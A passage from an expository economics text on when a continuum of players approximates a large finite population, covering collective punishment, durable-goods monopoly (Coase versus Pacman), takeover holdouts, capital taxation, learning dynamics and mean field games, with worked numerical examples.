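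In the public goods game, the best collective punishment is to stop contributing for good if too many contributions go missing in one round. Suppose people tremble 10 per cent of the time. Let F be the chance that the group collapses by bad luck, though everyone meant to contribute, and p the chance that Anna's contribution decides whether it does. Deliberately withholding her contribution raises the chance of collapse by 0.8p, since she would sometimes have failed to contribute anyway. Apart from terms that vanish as N grows, everyone contributes only if

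0.8p − F ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

So Anna's influence, p, has to exceed F, the chance of an accidental collapse. If the group collapses whenever more contributions than usual go missing, F is about one half and p is tiny. A more lenient threshold reduces both, but it reduces F faster. Anna's influence exceeds F only when the threshold is so lenient that a collapse would almost always be by a narrow margin, and by then both numbers are minute. The table gives the best threshold for three groups.

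| Group size | Contributions missing on average | Collapse if at least this many are missing | Least value of 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 213 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

Ten people can cooperate this way at δ = 0.89, but a thousand could not, even if they cared about as many rounds as there have been seconds since the Big Bang.

Better information does not help, because the group decides only whether to punish everybody, and one bit is enough to announce that decision. C therefore does not appear in the theorem. If people are patient enough to outweigh the exponential term and trembles are rare enough, the group can sustain cooperation by punishing everybody only when every contribution is missing.

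A few people who always defect made collective punishment useless among strangers at any discount factor δ. With only independent trembles, collective punishment can work in principle if people are patient enough, but a group of more than about a hundred would need an unrealistic amount of patience.

### Watching each producer

Quebec's maple syrup cartel avoids both problems because its federation monitors each member's sales, so the information it has grows with its membership. The cartel has 7,000 members, so a producer of average size who doubled her sales would add 0.014 per cent to the total, and nobody who saw only the price would notice. With a δ of 0.95 from one year to the next, (1 − δ)N is 350. Ignoring constants, the cartel would need information about hundreds of producers a year, while a price carries the equivalent of a few yes-or-no answers.

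Its punishments are individual too. It can impound a rule-breaker's syrup, impose fines, take legal action and ultimately seize the farm. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that fear of a price war does not seem to motivate members, and that the same is true of the farmers, fishers and herders in Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources. The comparison with their model is not exact, because the Canadian cartel has government backing and controls more than 90 per cent of the country's production, and producers who fear losing their farms don't need to worry about what other producers will do. The case is good evidence for how a large group monitors its members, but weaker evidence that such a group can enforce cooperation by itself.

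Whether the group rewards contributors or punishes non-contributors also matters. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) study populations in which some people never contribute, whatever the incentives. A large population then cannot provide a public good voluntarily, even if the group can pay individual contributors. Someone who never contributes still does better than the average member, so others would gain by imitating her. Provision becomes possible again if the group can punish non-contributors, as the federation does.

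## One large player and many small ones

The federation that runs Quebec's maple syrup cartel is a single decision-maker facing thousands of producers, all of whom can see what it does. Many economic models similarly have one seller, one bidder for a company or one government dealing with a crowd, and they treat only the crowd as a continuum. Nobody in the crowd then has a reason to make threats or build a reputation, though the large player may. This sometimes makes the crowd better off, because the large player has no reason to threaten a person whose choice doesn't matter.

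### A monopolist who competes with himself

In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a good that lasts forever and costs nothing to make might have no market power. After selling to the keenest buyers at a high price, the seller will want to cut the price to reach everyone else. The keenest buyers expect this and wait, so the seller has to start with a low price. In 1986 Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved that, with a continuum of buyers, the opening price falls to the lowest buyer valuation as the time between price changes shrinks to zero, provided that valuation exceeds the seller's cost. Economists call this the Coase conjecture.

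A seller faces a continuum of buyers in three equal groups, who value the good at 3, 2 and 1. Each group counts as one unit of demand. If the seller could commit to one price, he would choose 2 and earn 4. But once the first two groups have bought, he will sell to the third at 1, because otherwise he earns nothing more. Someone who values the good at 2 can therefore get 2 − 1 = 1 by waiting a round, which is worth δ today, so she pays at most 2 − δ now. At δ = 0.99 that is 1.01. The buyers who value the good at 3 would pay up to 1.03, but the extra 0.02 isn't worth losing the middle group's purchases in the first round. The seller therefore opens at 1.01, sells to two groups, sells to the third at 1 in the next round, and earns 3.01 in present value.

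If Anna, who values the good at 3, waits to buy, the sales figures don't change, so the next price doesn't either.

### Three buyers instead of three groups

Now suppose there are only three buyers, and everyone knows that Anna values the good at 3, Bob at 2 and Carla at 1. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) describes an equilibrium for such markets in which the seller always sets the price at the highest valuation among the remaining buyers, and each buyer accepts any price up to their own valuation. Economists call this equilibrium Pacman, after the video game, because the seller eats his way down the demand curve.

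If Anna refuses to pay 3, the seller asks for 3 again in the next round. She gains nothing whether she waits or buys, so she may as well buy. If the seller holds out for Anna, he can expect 3 + 2δ + δ². If he cuts the price to 2, he gets 4 from Anna and Bob at once and δ from Carla later. Holding out is better whenever δ is above about 0.62. At δ = 0.99 it earns him 5.96, which is almost the whole value of the good to all three buyers and nearly twice what he earns from the continuum.

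Bagnoli and colleagues point out that other well-known results about durable goods fail too. With a continuum of buyers, renting the good out is always more profitable than selling it, and a seller who could commit to future prices would always want to. Here, renting would earn the seller the equivalent of 4, since he would charge the rent equivalent to a sale price of 2. Committing to a schedule of prices would also earn 4, because Anna could then wait for the date of the price cut, whereas Pacman's price falls only when she buys.

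Anna does badly here because the seller notices that she hasn't bought, whereas people in earlier sections did badly because nobody would notice if they defected.

### How long the seller will wait for one person

The number of buyers matters for whether he would really hold out. Suppose there are n people at each valuation and everyone who values the good at 3 has bought except Anna. Keeping the price at 3 for another round earns an extra 1 from her, but it delays sales worth 2n + δn to everybody else. He holds out only if

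(1 − δ)(2n + δn) ≤ 1,

which means that (1 − δ)N can be at most about 1, where N is the total number of buyers. The same quantity decided whether strangers could cooperate by punishing only the people who had cheated them personally. At δ = 0.99 the Pacman strategies work for up to 99 buyers and at δ = 0.999 for up to 999. A seller who changes his price daily and discounts at 5 per cent a year could credibly wait for one person in a market of about 7,100.

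So the outcome here also depends on the order of limits. With a fixed number of buyers, the threat is credible if prices change often enough, but for a fixed δ it is not credible in a large enough market, even if the seller observes every purchase perfectly.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Pacman need not be the only equilibrium among a few buyers. Von der Fehr and Kuhn (1995) proved in *Coase versus Pacman* that it is the only one when the seller is patient enough. Montez (2013) explains in *Inefficient Sales Delays by a Durable-Good Monopoly* that this result requires each buyer's valuation to be large compared with the sum of all the lower ones.

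His simplest case has one buyer with a high valuation H and several with a low valuation L. Suppose the high buyer expects the price to be L in the next round. To avoid the delay, she will pay up to (1 − δ)(H − L) more than L now. If the seller asks for that premium, he delays his sales to the low buyers, which costs him (1 − δ) times their total valuation. The factor 1 − δ cancels, so more frequent price changes don't affect the comparison. If H − L exceeds the total valuation of the low buyers, he always asks for a premium, so she cannot reasonably expect L, and the argument repeats until the price reaches H. Otherwise he prefers to sell to everyone at L immediately, so her expectation is correct and Coase's outcome is also an equilibrium.

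The example with valuations 3, 2 and 1 falls exactly on the boundary. Once Anna has bought, the gap between Bob's and Carla's valuations is 1 and Carla's valuation is also 1, so the seller is indifferent between asking Bob for a premium and selling to both at 1. If buyers expect a price of 1, all three behave like buyers in a continuum and the seller earns about 3. If Carla valued the good at 0.9, this equilibrium would not exist.

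The condition for Pacman to be the only equilibrium is very demanding when there are many buyers. If each of twenty buyers valued the good at more than all the lower-value buyers did combined, the highest valuation would have to be over 260,000 times the lowest. So in ordinary markets with patient sellers, Pacman is a possible outcome, but the theory doesn't predict it. Montez shows that when there are two high-value buyers and the condition fails, the seller's profit can be anywhere between the Coase and Pacman levels.

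The smallest unit of money also matters. With a continuum of buyers and prices in whole pennies, von der Fehr and Kuhn find that Coase's outcome is practically the only equilibrium if buyers are patient enough. Such buyers will wait a round to save a penny, so the seller can't charge even a penny more for buying sooner. If there are finitely many buyers and finitely many prices, almost any outcome is possible. *Coase versus Pacman* attributes all this to the disadvantage of having to make moves that strongly affect other people. One buyer's refusal is such a move when there are only three buyers, as is a one-penny price cut when nobody minds waiting.

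Two features of real markets that these models leave out bring their predictions closer together. The first is uncertainty about valuations. Cason and Sharma studied a market with two buyers whose valuations the seller doesn't know, so a refusal doesn't prove that a high-value buyer remains. They found a unique equilibrium, the one Coase predicted.

The other is a deadline. *Bounds on the Profitability of a Durable Good Monopolist* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example with two rounds and four buyers, who value the good at 100, 85, 80 and 50. In the last round the seller charges the price that earns the most from the remaining buyers. He opens at 80, the first two buy, and he sells to the other two at 50, earning 260 in total. The second buyer would prefer to pay 50, but if she waited, the remaining valuations would be 85, 80 and 50, the seller's best price would be 80, and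 she would gain nothing. In a continuum, her waiting would not change the price.

A single fixed price would have earned 240 in this example. Berbeglia and colleagues prove that with a deadline, the profit is always between one and two times what the best single price would earn, however many buyers and rounds there are, as long as people with higher valuations buy no later than people with lower ones. With a continuum and a deadline, there is an equilibrium in which the seller earns about as much as with the best single price. Without a deadline, the ratio between the two profits can grow without limit. If the first buyer values the good at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on, Pacman would earn about 14 from a million buyers, while the best single price would earn 1.

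Having a finite number of buyers can also delay sales. Montez describes equilibria in which the seller keeps the price high until one of two keen buyers pays it, and then cuts it for everyone else. Suppose the two keen buyers value the good at 4, three others value it at 1, and the price is 1.4 until somebody buys. Each keen buyer waits, hoping that the other will buy first and bring the price down. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the first sale takes a year and a half on average, however often the seller could change the price. Montez offers this as an explanation of price cuts whose timing nobody can predict, such as Apple's $200 cut to the iPhone in September 2007. The mechanism is much less plausible for a phone, which has far more than two keen buyers, than for a machine that a handful of firms might buy.

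Real monopolists of durable goods do seem to have market power. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), the Coase conjecture fails even in a setting that should have suited it very well. This is weak evidence for Pacman, because the conjecture can also fail in a continuum. The same post discusses a model by Board and Pycia in which buyers have alternatives, such as another book or the library, and never come back after taking one. The seller isn't tempted to cut the price because the people who would have bought at a lower one are gone. Ausubel and Deneckere showed that fear of losing his reputation can also keep the seller's price high if some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs to make. Ortner's *Durable goods monopoly with stochastic costs* (2017) lets costs vary at random over time and finds that the seller keeps some market power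 if valuations come in separate steps, but not if they form a continuum.

### Shareholders who hold out

Small shareholders in a takeover are in a similar position to Anna. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each worth 10 under its present managers and 14 under a bidder. The bidder needs 51 shares to take control, and he offers 11 for each share on condition that he gets at least 51.

Grossman and Hart argued in 1980 that such a bid fails when shareholders are negligible. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed won't sell for less than 14, because her share will be worth 14 if she keeps it. The bidder therefore has to pay 14 and makes no profit to cover the cost of bidding. As a result, companies keep their current managers even when everyone would like to see them better managed.

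Bagnoli and Lipman showed in 1988 that finitely many shareholders can be pivotal. Suppose 100 people own one share each and exactly 51 of them sell. Any one of the 51 who kept her share would make the bid fail and be left with a share worth 10, so she prefers to sell for 11. The other 49 keep their shares, which are then worth 14. The bidder earns 3 on each of the 51 shares, or 153 in total.

Everyone would rather be one of the 49 who keep their shares, and the model does not determine who they are. A shareholder who sells gains 1 if the bid needs her share and loses 3 if the bid would have succeeded without it, so she sells only if the first is at least three times as likely as the second. If all 100 sell with the same probability, the bid then has less than one chance in ten billion of succeeding. Mistakes have a similar effect in a large company, even when everyone knows who is supposed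 to sell. If a million people own one share each and 1 per cent do the opposite of what they intend, nobody has more than about a 0.4 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, and the bid succeeds at most about once in 200 attempts. The bidder could improve his chances by offering more, but his profit on each share would shrink towards zero as they improved.

### A government that needs revenue

The third example is about taxes on capital. A government wants households to invest, so it promises not to tax the capital they build. But once the capital exists, taxing it does no further harm, whereas taxing labour discourages work. Households expect the government to break its promise, so they don't invest.

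Levine and Pesendorfer use a version in which the government can commit itself to a rule before households invest. Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, set out the payoffs. Each household has one unit of capital, which it can keep or invest at a return of, say, 10 per cent. The government then either confiscates all investments and the returns on them or imposes a labour tax, which costs each household 1.3. A household ends up with:

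| | Capital tax | Labour tax |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Keep** | 1 | −0.3 |

Suppose the government announces that it will tax capital if everybody invests everything, and labour otherwise. With finitely many households, whether ten or ten million, a household that does not invest its capital triggers the labour tax and gets −0.3 instead of 0. So everyone invests, and the government never taxes labour. In a continuum, a household that does not invest has no effect on which tax is used and gets 1, so the rule no longer gets people to invest. To keep them investing, the government can tax capital with a probability of at most 1 in 11. At that probability, everyone gets about −0.18. Unlike the buyers of the durable good, these households are worse off because each is negligible.

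A government that can't commit to a policy may still be able to build a reputation among a continuum of households, because everyone sees what it does. Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996), in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*, describe an economy in which capital lasts forever and nobody invests in any equilibrium, however patient people are, as long as the government is at least as patient as the households. They then suppose that households think there is a small chance that the government is a commitment type, locked into a particular policy. An ordinary government that is very patient can then do almost as well as if it could commit. Households can't hold out for a better policy, because nobody would notice a single household doing so.

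The same argument works for a durable-goods seller who is much more patient than his buyers. If the seller and the buyers are equally patient, the argument requires that people can undo their actions within a limited time. Households can rebuild their capital, but buyers leave the market for good once they have bought. Celentani and Pesendorfer give an example of this case in which reputation does not save the seller.

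### Noise that fades slowly enough

Levine and Pesendorfer showed that this conflict between finite populations and the continuum is general in a simple setting where one large player commits first. With finitely many small players and perfect observation, he can announce that he will reward them all if everyone does exactly what he wants and punish them all otherwise. Each small player is then pivotal, so he can get them to do anything that leaves them no worse off than the punishment would. In a continuum, he can get them to do only what each would choose given the policy she expects.

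Noise removes the conflict. In the tax example, let V be the amount by which one household's investment raises the probability of the capital tax. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that she invests only if

1.1 × (probability of the capital tax if she keeps her capital) ≤ 0.1 + 0.2V.

The probability of the capital tax when she invests is therefore at most about 0.09 + 1.18V. With perfect observation, V can be 1, in which case the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. If each household does the opposite of what it intends 1 per cent of the time, and the government taxes capital when enough people have invested, V is at most a contributor's chance of being pivotal under the best threshold for the public light. The probability of the capital tax is then at most 53 per cent among 100 households, 24 per cent among 1,000 and 9.6 per cent among a million, compared with 9.1 per cent in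 the continuum.

In the 1992 version of their paper, Levine and Pesendorfer say that the noise in the aggregate must disappear as the population grows, but not too rapidly. It must disappear because the large player sees the aggregate exactly in a continuum. It must not disappear too rapidly because one person's effect on the average also shrinks, in proportion to 1/N. Independent mistakes meet both requirements because the noise they add to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With a million households that each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the noise is about a hundred times as large as the effect of one household. If the noise shrank in proportion to 1/N², the large player could detect a single household's action from the average once the population was large enough.

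Barlo and Carmona take the opposite approach and change the continuum to match the finite population. They suppose that each person believes that she alone has a small weight ε in the aggregate, find the equilibria, and let ε shrink to zero. In the tax example, this restores the outcome in which everybody invests. It also removes some absurd equilibria. In a continuum of voters, no single vote affects the result, so any pattern of votes is an equilibrium, including one in which nobody votes. If each voter believes that she has a small weight, almost everybody votes for the party they like best, unless they all like the same one.

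Their method is convincing for voting, because each ballot has a small effect, and a small effect is enough when a voter has nothing else at stake. It is much less convincing for taxes, where it requires a government to notice one missing household among millions and change everyone's tax in response. Ordinary noise makes that impossible.

### Small players watched one by one

A tax office has a file on each household, so it might be able to respond to Anna's choice even when she hardly affects the average. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a large player who observes every small player separately. The equilibria still approach those of the continuum as the population grows, provided that his observations of each person are noisy and the number of actions he can choose from stays bounded.

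The second condition matters because information about Anna affects her only through what the large player does. A government choosing between two taxes can base its choice on a million files, but it still has only two options. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's limit on influence, which they used for groups without a large player, therefore applies here too.

If the government could also fine households individually, the number of its possible actions would double with every extra household, and the theorem would no longer apply. Suppose it always taxes capital and its files are wrong 1 per cent of the time. Keeping her capital gains Anna 1 and makes a fine 98 percentage points more likely, so a fine of about 1.02 is enough to make her invest, whatever the size of the population. Similarly, if the durable-goods seller knows what the good is worth to each buyer and can quote her a personal price,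 he can charge her its full value, however many other buyers there are. If he has to post one price for everybody, he must again wait for Anna.

Many real governments and firms fall between these cases. A government might set a separate tax for each town of 1,000 households. Each household matters as much as it would in a country of 1,000 households, so the probability of the capital tax could be as high as 24 per cent instead of 9.1 per cent, however many towns the country has. How well the continuum approximates such a country depends on the size of its towns, not on its total population.

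## Newcomers who choose by what they see others do

Many models of learning and social change describe people who follow what others do, with no government or monopolist at the centre. For example, farmers take up a crop because their neighbours grow it, or workers move into an industry because others have moved there. Economists usually assume that these people respond to the state of the population without trying to influence it, and describe the population with an equation that treats it as a continuum.

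### Following a fixed rule

In the simplest models, everyone follows a rule of behaviour and has no foresight. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) sharpens earlier results by Boylan and others on how closely a finite population in such a model follows a differential equation. In each period, N randomly chosen people, one after another, get a chance to change their strategy. The probability of each switch depends only on how many people currently use each strategy. The differential equation describes the expected change. Over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that the population strays from the equation's path by more than a given amount falls exponentially as N grows.

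For example, let everyone choose between A and B by looking at three random people and copying the majority. If x is the share using A, the equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

If 60 per cent start with A, everyone ends up at A under the equation. A population of 100 ends up at B instead about 8 per cent of the time, and a population of 1,000 does so about four times in a million.

If exactly half start with A, the equation implies that half will always use it. In a finite population, chance soon creates a small imbalance, which then grows by a factor of e every two periods. The typical imbalance reaches ten percentage points after about 5 periods among 10,000 people, 10 periods among a million and 19 among eight billion. Doubling the population keeps the equation accurate for only 0.7 periods longer.

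If people instead copy the less common choice in their sample of three, or the only choice if all three agree, the population moves towards an even split under the equation. But if chance makes the population unanimous, it stays unanimous, because nobody can copy a choice that has disappeared. Ten people become unanimous after about 30 periods on average, and 100 people after about 3 × 10¹⁵. Benaïm and Weibull prove that a population stays near a stable point for a time that grows exponentially with its size. They also prove that imitators of this kind eventually all make the same choice, but consider this of little practical importance in large populations.

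So a continuum describes a large population extremely well near a stable point and for only about log N periods near an unstable one.

### One person who looks ahead

People who follow a rule ignore whether their choice today will change what others do tomorrow. Economists often justify this by saying that the population is large. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, tested this justification by adding one rational player to a large population of learners. The learners use a form of fictitious play, in which each person expects future partners to behave as past partners did. He found that the rational player sometimes has a reason not to act myopically, because this kind of learning spreads behaviour by contagion.

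This example shows how one person might change what everyone else chooses. People meet in random pairs. Two people who both choose A get 3 each, two who both choose B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. Everyone remembers their last three partners and chooses whatever would have earned the most against them. At first, everyone chooses B.

Anna chooses A once, which lowers her payoff by 1 that round. Her partner Bob now remembers one A and two Bs, so he expects 1 from A and 2/3 from B. He chooses A for the next three rounds, and everyone he meets starts choosing it too. A spreads through a population of a million in about 25 rounds and a population of eight billion in about 40. From then on Anna gets 3 a round instead of 1. At δ = 0.95, those later gains are worth about 11 to her today in a population of a million and about 5 in a population of eight billion.

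If two people who choose A get only 1.5 each, Bob switches only if he sees A twice in three rounds. In a large population, he will almost never meet Anna twice that quickly, so her choice changes nothing and she may as well consider only her immediate payoff. Population size and patience are the same in both cases, but a tiny share of people choosing A grows in the first case and dies out in the second. Economists therefore have to check whether the population is at a stable point before treating a lone far-sighted person as negligible.

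### When newcomers see everything

In Iijima and Oyama's model, everyone looks ahead. Each of the N people leaves the population at a random time, after one unit of time on average, and a newcomer immediately replaces her. The newcomer sees what the current population is doing and makes one choice, which she keeps until she leaves. She discounts later payoffs at a rate r and also allows for the chance that she will have left by then. Choosing a career in a growing industry is an example of such a choice.

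In their public goods example, as in the game with the public light, each person's payoff is the share of people who contribute, minus a cost c if that person contributes. One possible rule is that a newcomer contributes if everybody else does and otherwise does not.

If Anna arrives when everyone contributes and contributes too, everyone will keep contributing, and her average payoff is 1 − c. If she doesn't, no later newcomer will contribute either. The existing contributors have committed themselves for life, so they stop only as they leave, and after a time t their share is about e^(−t). Anna's average payoff, weighted by discounting and her chance of still being there, is

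(1 + r) ∫ e^(−(1+r)t) × e^(−t) dt = (1 + r)/(2 + r).

She contributes if 1 − c is at least this large, which means that

c ≤ 1/(2 + r).

At r = 0.1 the limit is about 0.48. The exact limit for a finite population is slightly higher, by (1 + r)/((2 + r)N), because a free rider also loses the benefit of her own contribution.

Newcomers must also be willing to punish. When a newcomer sees that one person is not contributing, there is a 1/N chance that she is replacing that person and could restore full cooperation by contributing. Iijima and Oyama show that she still prefers not to contribute as long as the cost c is at least 1/N. With c = 0.3, the rule is therefore an equilibrium in any population of four or more.

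In a continuum, one free rider doesn't change what later newcomers see, so nobody contributes at any positive cost. Here that prediction is wrong for every large population when the cost is below 0.48, and it doesn't become more accurate as the population grows.

Even patient newcomers won't contribute if c is well above one half, because a free rider keeps benefiting from people who committed themselves before she arrived. Under this rule, one newcomer who free rides by mistake ends cooperation permanently.

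### When newcomers see imperfectly

Iijima and Oyama then assume that newcomers see only a noisy signal of the population's behaviour. A small change in the population must make only a small change in what a newcomer is likely to see. Formally, the signal must satisfy a Lipschitz condition: there is a constant L such that, if the share of contributors changes by some amount, the distribution of the signal changes by at most L times as much. Perfect observation violates this condition, because one missing contributor among a million changes the share by only a millionth but is certain to change what newcomers see.

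The condition holds if a newcomer looks at a fixed number of random people, or if she sees the true share plus a random error whose probabilities vary smoothly within its range. With a sample of ten from a population of N, one person's choice changes the probability of any observation by at most 10/N. Different people's errors can be related without violating the condition, because two newcomers almost never arrive at the same moment.

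The condition works because it limits how sharply newcomers can react. A newcomer who sees the exact share can switch from contributing to free riding when it falls by 1/N. With a noisy signal, the probability that a newcomer contributes changes gradually with the true share, whatever strategy newcomers follow. Random differences in tastes would also smooth the behaviour of myopic people, but these aren't enough for people who look ahead, because their future payoffs could still jump when the population changes slightly.

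Iijima and Oyama prove a stronger approximation than Benaïm and Weibull's, because a single population size N is large enough for every strategy, including every equilibrium. Benaïm and Weibull's result holds for one rule at a time, so the N needed could differ from rule to rule. The difference matters when people look ahead, because there may then be many equilibria, and their number may grow without limit as N does.

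They conclude that in a large enough population, each person's choice is nearly the best she could make if she believed, incorrectly, that it had no effect on anyone else. Nobody then contributes to the public good. The population size N needed for this result does not depend on the discount rate r, because newcomers stay for only one unit of time on average, so even those who don't discount the future care about only a limited stretch of it.

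The population may have to be very large for the continuum assumption to be a good approximation, because a noisy signal may still let free riding spread. Suppose newcomers look at ten people and contribute only if all ten do. Each free rider then leads about ten newcomers to free ride during an average stay. While there are few free riders, their number grows by a factor of about 8,000 per unit of time. In a population of a million, contributions collapse after about 1.3 units, when Anna still has a 27 per cent chance of being in the population.

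The table gives the highest cost at which this deters her from free riding, at r = 0.1. In the middle column, newcomers see the share of contributors with a uniformly distributed error of up to one percentage point, and they contribute if the figure they see is at least 99 per cent.

| Population | Exact share | Share within one point | Sample of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
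| 1 million | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Continuum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both noisy columns approach zero, but so slowly that the middle one would not fall below 0.1 until the population passed 10³². The delay before the collapse grows with log N, as it does for contagion among strangers, and a more precise signal shortens the delay.

These figures are the most favourable case for cooperation, because they assume that newcomers arrive almost certain that everyone contributes, and that a newcomer who sees any sign of free riding concludes that it is already widespread. Iijima and Oyama allow such beliefs because they take newcomers' initial beliefs as given. The figures also assume that nobody free rides by mistake. If even 1 per cent of newcomers did, contributions in a large population would collapse regardless of Anna's choice, as with the public light. So in practice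 the continuum model's prediction that nobody contributes is probably right for large populations, but mistakes are a better reason for it than noise in what newcomers see.

### Many equilibria or one

Noise has a different effect when people want to do what others do. Suppose newcomers choose between farming, which pays 0.6, and industry, which pays x, the share of people who work there. If r = 0.1 and newcomers see x exactly, many rules are equilibria. For example, newcomers might choose industry whenever at least 30 per cent work there, or only when at least 80 per cent do. Iijima and Oyama's results imply that in a population of 11 or more, any threshold between 24 and 100 per cent gives an equilibrium, as does everyone choosing farming whatever x is.

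Now suppose newcomers see the share of people in industry with a very small error, and choose industry when the share they see is above some threshold z. There is a tipping point close to z, and industry takes over if the true share starts above it and disappears if the share starts below. A newcomer who sees exactly z doesn't know which side of the tipping point the population is on.

At the tipping point, the share of newcomers who choose industry must equal the share already there, which is about z. So when the true share is at the tipping point, a newcomer sees a figure above z with probability z. A newcomer who sees exactly z should therefore think the true share is above the tipping point with probability 1 − z, which makes her more pessimistic the higher the threshold is.

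If industry takes over, she also gains from starting at a share of about z instead of from nothing. These effects almost cancel, and her average payoff from industry is about

0.476 + 0.048z.

This is at most 0.524, whatever the threshold. Farming gives her 0.6, so she would choose farming, and no threshold can be an equilibrium. Everyone choosing industry regardless of what they see isn't an equilibrium either, because a newcomer who sees almost nobody there would expect only about 0.476. The only equilibrium left is for everyone to farm, although they would all get 1 if they all worked in industry.

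Iijima and Oyama prove this for any choice between two actions in which each becomes more attractive as more people take it, apart from one borderline case. When people are patient enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose the action that would be best if every split of the population between the two actions were equally likely. Industry's average payoff across these splits is 0.5, so patient newcomers choose industry if farming's payoff is below 0.5. The shift is quick because 95 per cent of the population has been replaced after three units of time.

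A continuum in which people see the state exactly has this equilibrium and many others. Small noise rules out the others only if the population is large relative to the noise. If the error is at most 0.1 percentage points and there are fewer than 500 people, a newcomer can work out the exact number in industry from any figure they see, and all the other equilibria are possible again. Letting the noise vanish before the population grows therefore leaves many equilibria, while reversing the order leaves only one.

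A finite population can sometimes reach the same answer without noise. Iijima and Oyama cite a model by Lawrence Blume in which infinitely lived people see the state exactly and can change their actions from time to time. If they are patient enough, they always choose the action that is best against an even split, because each of them has some influence. In the continuum version nobody has any influence, and there are many equilibria again.

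Whether one equilibrium is selected also depends on how fast people learn. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025), a continuum of people repeatedly choose whether to take a risk whose payoff depends on an unknown fundamental and on the share who took it in the previous period. Suppose that leaving money in a bank pays 0.7 plus the share of depositors who left theirs in last period, and withdrawing it pays 1. Depositors start out unsure of the 0.7 and learn about it privately.

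If depositors get one independent piece of evidence each period, they all end up keeping their money in the bank, even after an initial panic. If they meet at random and pool everything they know, the evidence each person has doubles every period, and an initial panic can last forever. Koh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on whether the precision of people's beliefs grows more slowly or faster than the square of time. They treat depositors as myopic, which loses no generality in a continuum.

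### Mean field games

Mathematicians study similar problems as mean field games, which were introduced independently by Huang and colleagues and by Lasry and Lions. The inspiration came from physicists' models of large systems of particles, according to *Dynamic population games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021). In the standard version, each player steers a position that also moves at random, and her payoff depends on her own position and the distribution of everyone else's. The players might be firms adjusting their capacity or drivers choosing routes. In a continuum, an equilibrium is a predicted path for the distribution that comes true if every player does what is best given the prediction.

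People in a large finite population can use a continuum equilibrium. *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2025) gives an example with two roads. The journey time in hours equals the share of drivers on the road if they take the wide one, and twice the share on the road if they take the narrow one. In a continuum, a third of drivers take the narrow road and everyone's journey lasts 40 minutes. If each of 100 drivers takes the narrow road with probability one third, a driver who always took the wide road would save only 12 seconds on average. The paper also shows that this method can fail if players' strategies in the continuum don't vary continuously with their characteristics.

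*A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts* (Yang 2015) extends the idea to games with many periods. With enough firms in the market, a firm can set its price by a continuum rule that depends only on its own stock and costs, ignoring past prices and its rivals' stocks, and still earn nearly as much as it could. Yang does not say in general how many firms this takes, but mentions calculations for a similar pricing problem that suggest a few dozen may be enough.

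Like the earlier results, these do not show whether a large finite population has other equilibria. For their newcomers, Iijima and Oyama show that under a slightly stronger assumption about the signals, every equilibrium of a large enough finite population is an approximate equilibrium of the continuum, and vice versa.

In 2020, Daniel Lacker proved a similar result for mean field games that end at a fixed date. Players can see and react to everyone's position, but as the number of players grows, their equilibria approach those of the continuum, possibly with extra randomness that everyone shares. The result holds even when the continuum has several equilibria.

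Pierre Cardaliaguet and Catherine Rainer found an example with the opposite conclusion. Their players care only about their average payoff over an infinite future, and their strategies can depend on everything they have seen. The game with a continuum of players has a single equilibrium, but the finite games have many equilibrium payoffs, and a wide range of them remains as the number of players grows.

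The length of the game matters because each player's position moves randomly. Suppose Anna is supposed to stay still but secretly drifts by 0.1 per unit of time, while chance moves her by about √t in t units. After 100 units she has drifted by 10, and chance has typically moved her by 10 as well, so the others can't tell whether she drifted on purpose. If they punish everyone who has moved that far, they will punish constantly, because chance will have moved many honest players as far. In a game that ends after 100 units, each player therefore has little influence on the others when there are many of them, just as independent mistakes hide a missing contribution to a public good.

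Deliberate drift becomes easier to distinguish from chance over a longer period. After about 4,600 units of time, 100 players can detect a drift of this size with 99.9 per cent reliability while keeping the chance of accusing any honest player below 1 per cent. A million players need about 7,600 units. Players who care only about their long-run average payoff lose nothing by waiting that long, so the threat of punishment can deter deviations in a population of any finite size. If they discounted the future by even 1 per cent per unit of time, a punishment 4,600 units away would have practically no effect on their decisions.
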